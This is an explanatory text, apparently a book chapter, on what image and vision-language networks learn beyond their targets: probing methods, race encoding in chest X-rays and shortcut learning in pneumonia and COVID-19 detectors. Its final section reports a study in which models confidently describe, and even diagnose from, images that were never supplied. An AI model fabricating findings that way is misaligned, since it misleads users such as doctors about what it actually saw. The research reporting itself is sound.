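The training target also affects what a network learns to detect, even when the images are the same. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity to the overall arrangement of a picture. Each trial showed an original image and two scrambled versions with the same local textures, and the task was to pick out the original. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of images, or to match images with captions, did better than networks trained to classify, and some did better than the human volunteers. Further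 training on classification made the scores much worse. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier can often succeed by finding local parts and ignoring how they fit together, which is consistent with the known preference of many image classifiers for texture over shape. The measurements came from the final layer, so earlier layers may have kept some of the lost sensitivity.

For the bakery's network, the rule gives these forecasts:

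| Property of the loaf | In the photograph? | Predicts "burnt"? | Easy to extract? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark crust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learned early |
| Rack lines, while oven B's thermostat is faulty | Yes | Usually | Yes | Learned as a shortcut |
| Rack lines, in a normal month | Yes | No | Yes | Training gives no reason to learn them, but a probe may still find them |
| A crack pattern that matters only for certain loaf shapes | Yes | Yes | No | Learned late or never |
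| Smell | No | Yes | No | Impossible |

The "easy to extract" column is the least reliable, because people tend to fill it in based on what they would notice themselves, and networks can easily extract features that people cannot see at all.

### What a video model picked up

The rule suggests that a broad training target will produce many unplanned detections, because more features help a system meet it. Predicting how a video continues is a very broad target, since the prediction depends on where one object ends and another begins, which things are heavy, and what happens to a reflection when the camera moves.

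In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Veo 3, a model that generates an eight-second video from a starting image and a written instruction. They generated 18,384 videos and reported that Veo 3 could do many visual tasks it had not been trained or adapted for. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and the objects fade away. The best of ten attempts scored 0.77 on a standard measure, compared with 0.90 for a specialised system. When Veo 3 outlined whole objects, the best frame from ten attempts overlapped the correct regions by 0.74 on average, where 1 would be perfect.

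Veo 3 also solved 78% of small mazes (5 × 5 squares) within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Veo 3 would need only a 14% chance per attempt to reach 78% in ten. These figures are good evidence that an ability exists, which is what an auditor looking for unplanned detections needs to know. A user who gets one video and can't tell whether it is right needs a much higher chance of success per attempt.

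Two things make it harder to draw conclusions about training from these results. First, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably supplied the solutions to some tasks, such as Sudoku. But they found that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. Second, the training data may include many examples relevant to an ability that nobody trained for. Veo 3 outlined objects better when the instruction asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because so much footage uses green screens.

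Someone using the rule could have predicted that a video model would be able to find edges and objects, but not how often it would succeed or that the background colour would matter.

### Abilities that arrive late

The rule is also little help in predicting when during training a system will learn to detect something. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, followed the training of models similar to CLIP, a widely used vision-language model that learns to match photographs with their captions instead of writing answers. They made 3,000 images, each with a sentence written in it, and tested whether the model could pick that sentence from a list.

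The training images came from the web, and many of them probably had their own captions printed in them, so reading would have helped from the start. But the models could hardly read until they had processed about 200 million examples. Their ability to recognise objects improved steadily, while reading appeared suddenly. The same thing happened in three training runs of different lengths. Among 114 publicly available models, reading appeared only in those that could already classify about 40% of the images in a standard object test. An audit at 150 million examples would therefore have missed the finished model's ability to read.

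Park and colleagues suggest that this kind of training favours general meaning first and symbols later, but they did not test that explanation. Their models' reading ability was also limited. The models matched a written sentence to the correct text more than 70% of the time, but to a photograph of what it described less than 10% of the time, or about 20% for a larger model.

A score can jump suddenly even when the network changes gradually. In the worked example, accuracy jumps from 80% to 100% around step 735, although both weights change smoothly. Some researchers suspect that many reported jumps also come from gradual changes. To check this, Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that language models gave to the correct next word or symbol, which can rise gradually even while the top answer is still wrong. They found that this probability also jumped in their tests.

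They also found that the timing depends partly on luck. They used ten versions of each of several language models, and the versions differed in their random starting weights. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models learned to do it early, some late and some never. At the two largest sizes, all ten versions learned it, but at different points in training.

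The jump came when certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to draw on, learned useful patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from a model that had just acquired the ability into its last saved version before the jump. This recovered most of the missing performance, so learning the right patterns had been the main obstacle.

These were small language models, the largest with 410 million weights, and the tasks were simple, so the timing may not vary as much in large vision systems. But the finding is a reason to test a retrained system as if it were new, even if its design and data haven't changed. The old version's test results are a good guide to what to test for.

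### Three models and 301 artworks

Similar systems from different makers can diverge even more. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) gave 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century to three models that match images with text: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and Google's SigLIP. Each model turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, which act as coordinates that place pictures close to phrases that match them. Boisnard drew a line from the phrase "building-landscape" to the phrase "human body-face" and measured where each artwork fell along it.

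OpenAI's CLIP placed 59.7% of the artworks towards the human body, the LAION version 52.1% and SigLIP only 6.9%. SigLIP put Vermeer's *The Wine Glass* on the landscape side, although it shows people.

The percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement. They depend on where the midpoint of the line falls in each model, and a small shift could move many pictures across it without changing their order. The AUC from the loaf example would avoid this problem, but it requires human judgements of which pictures show a body, and Boisnard reports only the models' own placements. Choosing between body and building also makes little sense for a painting of people in a room, which contains both.

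But the order of the pictures also differed. SigLIP gave its highest body scores to academic and naturalistic nudes, while four of the LAION version's top ten were by Francis Bacon, who painted distorted figures. Boisnard suspects that the captions in SigLIP's training data described modern paintings as "expressionism" or "modern art" and rarely mentioned bodies. That would fit the rule, since a body that the caption doesn't mention doesn't help match the picture with its text. But Google has not published those captions, and SigLIP differs from the other two in both training method and data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

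A museum that used one of these models to find every painting with a human figure could lose most of its results by switching to another. The museum could not predict this loss from the description "matches images with text".

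## Testing for an attribute nobody asked for

Knowing how a system learned can suggest what it might detect. Someone who already suspects a particular attribute, such as a patient's race, can test for it directly:

1. **Choose the attribute and find labels for it.** The labels usually come from records the system never received. This step limits the whole test, because nobody finds an attribute they didn't think of labelling. Researchers who tried sex on photographs of the retina, for example, found that networks could predict it.
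2. **Train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the raw input.** If it succeeds on new cases, the information is present.
3. **Probe the system itself.** If the probe succeeds, the system encodes the information.
4. **Intervene.** Change or remove the traces of the attribute and watch the output. If the output changes, the system uses them.
5. **Repeat the test on data from other places and equipment.**
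6. **Run controls** to find out how well the probe scores when there is nothing for it to find.

The results of steps 2 and 3 are a check on each other. By the data processing inequality, a representation cannot contain more information about race than the X-ray it came from. If the probe clearly beats the direct classifier on the same test cases, something probably went wrong in training the direct classifier.

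### How much a probe learns by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so its success may owe more to the probe than to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

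selectivity = score on the real attribute − score on the control

Suppose a linear probe scores 0.86 on the attribute and 0.52 on the control, while a more powerful probe scores 0.88 and 0.74. The second probe scores higher on the attribute, but its selectivity is only 0.14, compared with 0.34 for the first. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than more complex ones at similar accuracy. They also found that a trained representation gave similar accuracy to a random one but much higher selectivity.

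The same idea works for medical images, because patients recur in a collection as words do in a text. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, has several images per patient on average. An auditor can give each patient a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe does well on new images, it is identifying patients from its training data, and the race probe may be doing the same. Putting all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data prevents this.

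Another control measures how much of a probe's score comes from recognising groups. If two hospitals have different racial mixes, a probe can predict race fairly well by recognising the hospital. The auditor can shuffle the race labels among the patients of each hospital, which preserves each hospital's mix but breaks the link with individuals. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can then score above an AUC of 0.5 only by telling the hospitals apart. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to two language models, where a probe for success could have scored well by recognising which position a state came from. The real probes beat the controls, whose labels were shuffled within each position, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

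*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity on the grounds that fixed random labels are unlike language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the attribute. These objections make high selectivity weaker evidence than the survey suggests, though low selectivity is still a useful warning. An auditor should also probe a copy of the network with random weights, the control that changed the interpretation of number units.

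### Race in nine collections of images

The best-known use of step 2 is by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine collections of medical images. On chest X-rays the networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, and on the other images they distinguished only Black and White patients.

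| Collection | Type of image | Patients | Images | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 53,073 | 228,915 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 65,400 | 223,414 | 0.98 |
| Emory chest X-rays | Chest X-ray | 90,518 | 227,872 | 0.99 |
| National Lung Screening Trial | Chest CT | 512 | 198,475 | 0.96 |
| Emory chest CT | Chest CT | 560 | 187,513 | 0.87 (external) |
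| RSNA pulmonary embolism, Stanford part | Chest CT | 254 | 72,329 | 0.90 (external) |
| Emory mammograms | Mammogram | 27,160 | 86,669 | 0.81 |
| Emory cervical spine | Neck X-ray | 997 | 10,358 | 0.91 |
| Digital Hand Atlas | Hand X-ray | 691 | 691 | 0.87 |

"External" in the table means that the network was trained on images from the National Lung Screening Trial and tested on images from a hospital whose images it had never processed. Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on each of the three chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. Including these external tests, the AUCs on chest X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across all three racial groups. The lowest was for Asian patients at Emory, when the network had been trained on MIMIC-CXR.

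The AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 come from averaging the network's predictions over all the slices of a CT scan. On single slices, the AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. Averaging made the weak signal in each slice clearer, as it did with the pulse in a video of a face.

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a model with radiologists and found significantly more demographic information in the model's representation than in the radiologists' judgements.

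These results are strong evidence that medical images contain information about race. They don't show whether models trained for other tasks use it, because the networks were given race labels and trained to predict race. In the article's discussion, Gichoya and colleagues argue that the results, together with earlier reports of unequal diagnostic performance, suggest that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they did not test this experimentally.

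### What did not explain the result

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for something ordinary that differs between racial groups and might give race away. Their main method was to predict race from the suspected factor alone:

| Factor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |

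None predicted race nearly as well as the networks that had the images. Race prediction also worked within each band of body-mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, and for patients whose X-rays showed no disease. It still worked when the researchers cut off the brightest parts of the images to remove bone density, although they could not check whether some bone remained.

However, a network trained on data in which disease was equally distributed across races had an AUC of only 0.75. If balancing the data also made the training set much smaller, that could explain some of the drop. Still, the result makes it harder to rule out disease as part of the explanation, even though healthy patients' X-rays clearly contain information about race.

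A weak cue can also contribute to a strong result. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to d ≈ 0.54, and an AUC of 0.97 to d ≈ 2.66. Combining n independent cues multiplies d by √n, so 24 cues with an AUC of 0.65 would together reach 0.97. Real cues overlap, so reaching 0.97 would take more of them, but an image contains many cues that a network receiving all of it could use.

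### Filters, tiny images and patches

Gichoya and colleagues removed information in several ways to test whether race was visible in only one place or at only one level of detail. If it was, removing that part should have stopped the networks from predicting race.

An image combines broad changes in brightness with fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps the broad changes and produces a blur, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine detail. The filter's diameter sets the dividing line between the two. With low-pass filtering, performance dropped markedly only at a diameter of around ten, when the image was already badly degraded. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, by which point the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

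Shrinking the images also had surprisingly little effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more. It fell at lower resolutions but was still better than chance at 4 × 4. Adding noise gave AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80, and blurring gave 0.64 to 0.72.

The researchers also divided X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole picture, although some parts contained little information about race. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with both. Covering the regions that seemed most important to a network lowered its AUC, but never below 0.67.

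Information about race is therefore widespread and redundant. The filter experiments don't show which information a network would normally rely on, because the researchers trained new networks on the filtered images. A network that can use fine detail alone may ignore it when given the whole image. The redundancy also makes step 4 harder for an auditor than it was in the bakery, where someone could paint out the rack lines, because an X-ray has no equivalent part to paint out.

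### Counting grey pixels

Since sixteen pixels were enough to beat chance, the arrangement of the pixels may hardly matter. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, using 298,827 X-rays from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, they kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. From these 255 numbers, a set of decision trees distinguished Black patients from all others with a reported AUC of 0.77.

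There are reasons to doubt the AUC of 0.77 for the pooled data. The same method scored only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other hospitals. Its reported accuracy on the pooled data was 68.5%, lower than the roughly 75% that always answering "not Black" would have achieved. A neural network on the same data had nearly the reverse figures, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68, so the trees' accuracy and AUC may have been swapped. If so, the highest AUC among the paper's main results would be 0.74, for Black against White patients at one of the centres.

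Pooling could also help a classifier without telling it anything about patients' bodies. A yes-or-no cue has an AUC of

0.5 + (p − q)/2

where p and q are the shares of the two groups that have it. According to the paper's counts, 55% of the Black patients' images came from outside MIMIC-CXR, compared with 28% of everyone else's. A program that recognised only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.63. The grey values might well reveal this, because the MIMIC-CXR images came ready-made while the researchers converted the other files themselves. Shuffling the labels within each source would have measured the effect.

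When Burns and colleagues restricted one test to a single scanner model, a fixed tube voltage, a narrow range of exposures, and male inpatients aged 60 to 80, grey values still gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69. AUCs in other controlled tests varied more, from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.75. Burns and colleagues also point out that counting pixels does not remove the effect of body build, since a larger body changes how much of the image is bright or dark.

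### How the hospital took the picture

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) studied two popular chest X-ray collections and found that the technical settings for taking and processing images also influence networks trained to predict race. He found that this influence partly reflects biases in the original clinical data. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, identify view position as a major contributor.

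View position is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters through the back. For a patient in bed, staff often use a portable machine, and the beam enters through the front. If one racial group in a collection has more bedside images, a network can learn something about race from the view.

Earlier work had found that disease models miss disease more often in some underserved groups. Lotter also reduced this bias by adjusting the model's scores for the technical differences, without using race or other demographic information. For example, if a model scores standing patients 0.1 lower than equally ill patients in bed, a single cutoff will miss more disease in standing patients, and therefore in whichever group has more of them. A separate cutoff for each view corrects the error without using the patient's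 race.

Gichoya and colleagues claim in their abstract that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates". That broad claim is hard to reconcile with Lotter's results. Gichoya and colleagues argued against local differences in imaging as an explanation by noting that two of their collections came from patients imaged in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably" without regard to race. Lotter's findings make that a risky assumption for any clinical collection. In their discussion section, Gichoya and colleagues are more careful and allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

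View position cannot explain most of the result either. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had bedside images, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require the shares to differ by 94 percentage points. Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single scanner model and got an AUC of 0.99, whether or not they held the voltage and exposure constant. The evidence so far suggests that acquisition settings contribute, but that no single factor tested is enough and much of the signal remains unexplained.

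### What disease models encode

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same research, includes a test that is not in the main text of the journal article. The researchers trained one network to find disease in MIMIC-CXR images and another to recognise individual patients. For step 3, they replaced each network's final layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.86 with the disease network and 0.83 with the patient-recognition network.

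In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to several disease models and to images of skin and eyes. They found significant information about age, race and sex in every case.

The amount varies widely, however. Sutariya and Petersen probed a disease network of the same design, also trained on MIMIC-CXR, and got an AUC of only 0.64, or 0.62 on the CheXpert collection. They used only frontal images and one per patient, which removed some of the clues from view position and repeated patients. Their MIMIC-CXR test set also contained equal numbers of positive cases of each disease from each racial group, so disease was little help in guessing race. They predicted four groups, including Hispanic patients, whom the earlier study excluded. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered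 most, but a figure for encoded race clearly depends on the test data as well as the network.

Testing for an encoded attribute also requires the right baseline. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined how to tell whether a model uses the information it encodes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Sutariya and Petersen summarise this line of work as finding that disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. If general visual features are enough to read race from an X-ray, training on disease may have added little to the encoding.

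This may also help explain a conflicting result that Gichoya and colleagues discuss. An earlier study predicted race from 1,296 chest X-rays with an AUC of only 0.66. Its researchers had trained their network on other X-rays and then adjusted only the final layers. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that mismatched labels caused the poor result. But adjusting only the final layers is also close to probing, and a probe can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

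### From encoding to use

Suppose a disease model's representation is two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and race can be read only from r₂. If the disease score is 3r₁, the model encodes race but does not use it. If the score is 3r₁ + 0.5r₂, and the average r₂ differs by 2 between two groups, the r₂ term alone makes their average scores differ by 1. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for models that serve as a starting point for many medical tasks.

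Real representations have hundreds of numbers, and the same numbers may carry both disease and race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined the three directions in which representations varied most, because these mainly separated healthy patients from sick ones. The study balanced the test data for race, age and disease, then compared the sexes and pairs of racial groups along these directions. Significant differences appeared in 10 of 12 comparisons for a foundation model, a large network that others build on, and in 4 of 12 for a network trained directly on disease. A disease classifier will draw on these directions, so the overlap makes it more likely that the classifier uses race or sex, but a correlation doesn't prove that it does.

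*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead tests whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also produce less equal results for patients. This comes closer to testing whether a model uses the attribute, especially if the researcher controls how strongly each model encodes it.

The most direct intervention is to erase the attribute from the representation and recalculate the output. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network's output depends on the information. A network can hold the same information in several directions, so the auditor should train a new probe after the removal to check what is left.

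### Encoding and exposure

A representation that reveals a patient's age, race and sex might also make it easier to single that patient out. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested this with three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a representation for other programs to use. They froze the encoders and trained linear probes on 15,000 patients from CheXpert, with these AUCs:

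| Encoder | Background | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Race was almost as readable from DINOv2, a non-medical encoder, as from the radiology encoder. This again suggests that a network doesn't need much medical training to pick up race.

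"Exposure" in the title refers to membership inference, which is finding out whether a patient's records were in the training data. It does not refer to X-ray dose or the use of race in diagnosis. Membership can be sensitive if, for instance, everyone in the data attended a particular clinic.

To measure it, Askari and Golnari trained 200 small disease classifiers on each encoder's representations. Each classifier learned from a random half of 10,500 patients, so every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. A classifier tends to be more confidently right about X-rays it learned from. For each X-ray, they compared the scores from the 100 classifiers that had trained on it ("in") with those from the 100 that had not ("out"):

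θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ is the average score and σ its standard deviation. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, θ is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. If the scores follow bell curves, θ is the AUC for telling the two kinds of classifier apart. A patient's vulnerability is the highest θ among that patient's X-rays. The scores depend on the correct diagnoses as well as the image, so an attacker using this method would need both.

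For each patient, they then compared this vulnerability with the probability that the probe gave to the patient's recorded age group, race or sex, adjusted for the size of the group. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the association was practically zero, with correlations between −0.035 and 0.035. Askari and Golnari had decided in advance to count a correlation as zero only if its whole margin of error lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and every comparison met that standard. On a second collection, which had no race labels, 22 of 28 comparisons met it. In the other six, which all concerned age, stronger encoding went with lower vulnerability.

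The type of classifier and the length of its training mattered much more. With RAD-DINO, membership inference reached an overall AUC of 0.69 on a linear classifier and 0.91 on a larger one trained for 30 passes through the data, although the larger classifier was no better at finding disease. After five passes, the larger classifier leaked no more about membership than the linear one.

The result applies to differences between patients within one model. The encoders that encoded demographics more strongly also leaked more, but three encoders are too few to establish a pattern. When the probe identifies sex almost perfectly, as with RAD-DINO, there is little meaningful variation between patients to compare with their vulnerability.

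Erasing the demographic information that a linear probe could detect left the leakage almost unchanged, although it narrowed some gaps between age groups in missed disease. After the erasure, a more powerful probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.99, so the test covers only the information that is easiest to extract. It also covers only leakage about the small classifiers' own training data. The RAD-DINO encoder had already been trained on CheXpert images, and the study did not measure how much information about those patients can be recovered from the encoder itself.

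## Separating a real signal from an artefact

Surprisingly, a network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. At least as surprisingly, another can predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drinks beer. Either result could be a discovery about the body or an artefact, a pattern that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the thing they want to detect. The score alone can't distinguish the two, because an artefact may predict the label as well as a real signal does, or better.

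Suppose a team pools X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A supplied 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. The team's model learns only to recognise the hospital, and gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. Its AUC is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80, even though it has learned nothing about the disease. Testing it on new patients from the same two hospitals would confirm the 0.80, but the model would be useless to a doctor at hospital A because all of her patients get the same score. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have revealed the problem, because it is 0.5 in both.

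### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Something similar happened with pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital's images were also labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

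The researchers trained one network on each of the two larger collections and a third on both, with these AUCs on new images:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the bottom row is higher than the same network's AUC at either hospital alone. By the study's counts, in about 73% of the pairs in the pooled data, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

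In Indiana, the network trained on both collections scored about as well as it had within Mount Sinai. It mainly lost the advantage of telling two hospitals apart. Indiana had only 39 positive images, however, so the true score could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake. The researchers later found that the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

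To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Since the groups were otherwise similar, this is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the network to rely on which hospital a patient came from.

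### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. In the two-hospital example, all the sick patients would come from A and all the healthy ones from B, so a detector that only recognised the hospital would have an AUC of 1.0.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on a second dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on their own data and badly on the first, even though the second dataset's positive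 and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Any unnatural edit might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. This is a much better test than painting out the bakery's rack lines and seeing how the score changes, because it measures the effect of the editing itself.

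DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of it disappeared at new hospitals, and they argued that shortcuts could explain some of the rest. Networks can detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals outside their training data, so a COVID-19 detector that relied on either could keep part of its score there. The study showed that these shortcuts were available but did not measure how much the detectors used them, so "a minority" is a reasonable guess.

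A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

### Refried beans

A network that detects pneumonia or COVID-19 may use real signs of disease as well as shortcuts. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose targets for which real signs in a knee X-ray would be implausible. They trained networks to predict whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

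The researchers do not think knees contain information about beans. They also reject chance as an explanation, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health, where they work, points to differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Trying to remove these helped only slightly, because the networks then learned other hidden patterns. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

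A model can reach an AUC of 0.63 from a single weak clue, such as a yes-or-no feature found in 60% of one group and 34% of the other. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans than people near another, the model may reach that score just by recognising the clinic.

Beer is a harder case because men drink more beer than women on average and usually have larger bones, so some of the 0.73 could come from differences in the patients' bodies. That part would be a real signal and might hold up at other clinics, but it would not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

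### Two networks and a titanium alloy

Two networks can reach similar accuracy even when only one has learned what its makers wanted. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes an example from Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University, published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. The networks had to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy.

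The input was X-ray diffraction data. When X-rays pass through a crystal, the regularly spaced atoms scatter them, and the scattered waves reinforce each other only at certain angles. The resulting bright spots or rings are Bragg reflections. Their positions depend on how the atoms are arranged, so they differ between alpha and beta. Their brightness indicates how much of each is present.

The first network had trained on everyday photographs, and the second had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. After final training on the same 250 experimental patterns, both did well on ordinary tests. But robustness tests and maps of the image regions that influenced their outputs showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

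Radar Digital does not explain why noise would correlate with the proportions of alpha and beta. With only 250 patterns, measuring samples of similar composition on the same day or with the same settings would be enough to cause it. Simulated patterns have no measurement day or machine settings, which may be why training on them helped. The result shows that two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in what they detect, but it comes from one alloy and two networks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in materials science.

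### Answers about images that were never there

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can also score well without using the image. In *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that they tested 12 models. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors.

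More than 60% of the time on average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt, which the researchers call a mirage. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Three models asked to name a celestial object chose Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

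In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 200 requests for each of five kinds of medical image. Every request included a line stating that one image was attached, but none was. Across the five kinds, the model diagnosed diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Some of these diagnoses, such as heart attacks, would need urgent treatment. If an upload fails in a hospital's software, a doctor could therefore receive a convincing report on an X-ray that the model never had.

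Mirages also inflate benchmark scores. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard sets of visual questions, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model's mirage score is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models averaged 70% to 80%. GPT-5.1, for instance, correctly answered 456 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (43.8%) without the images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%.

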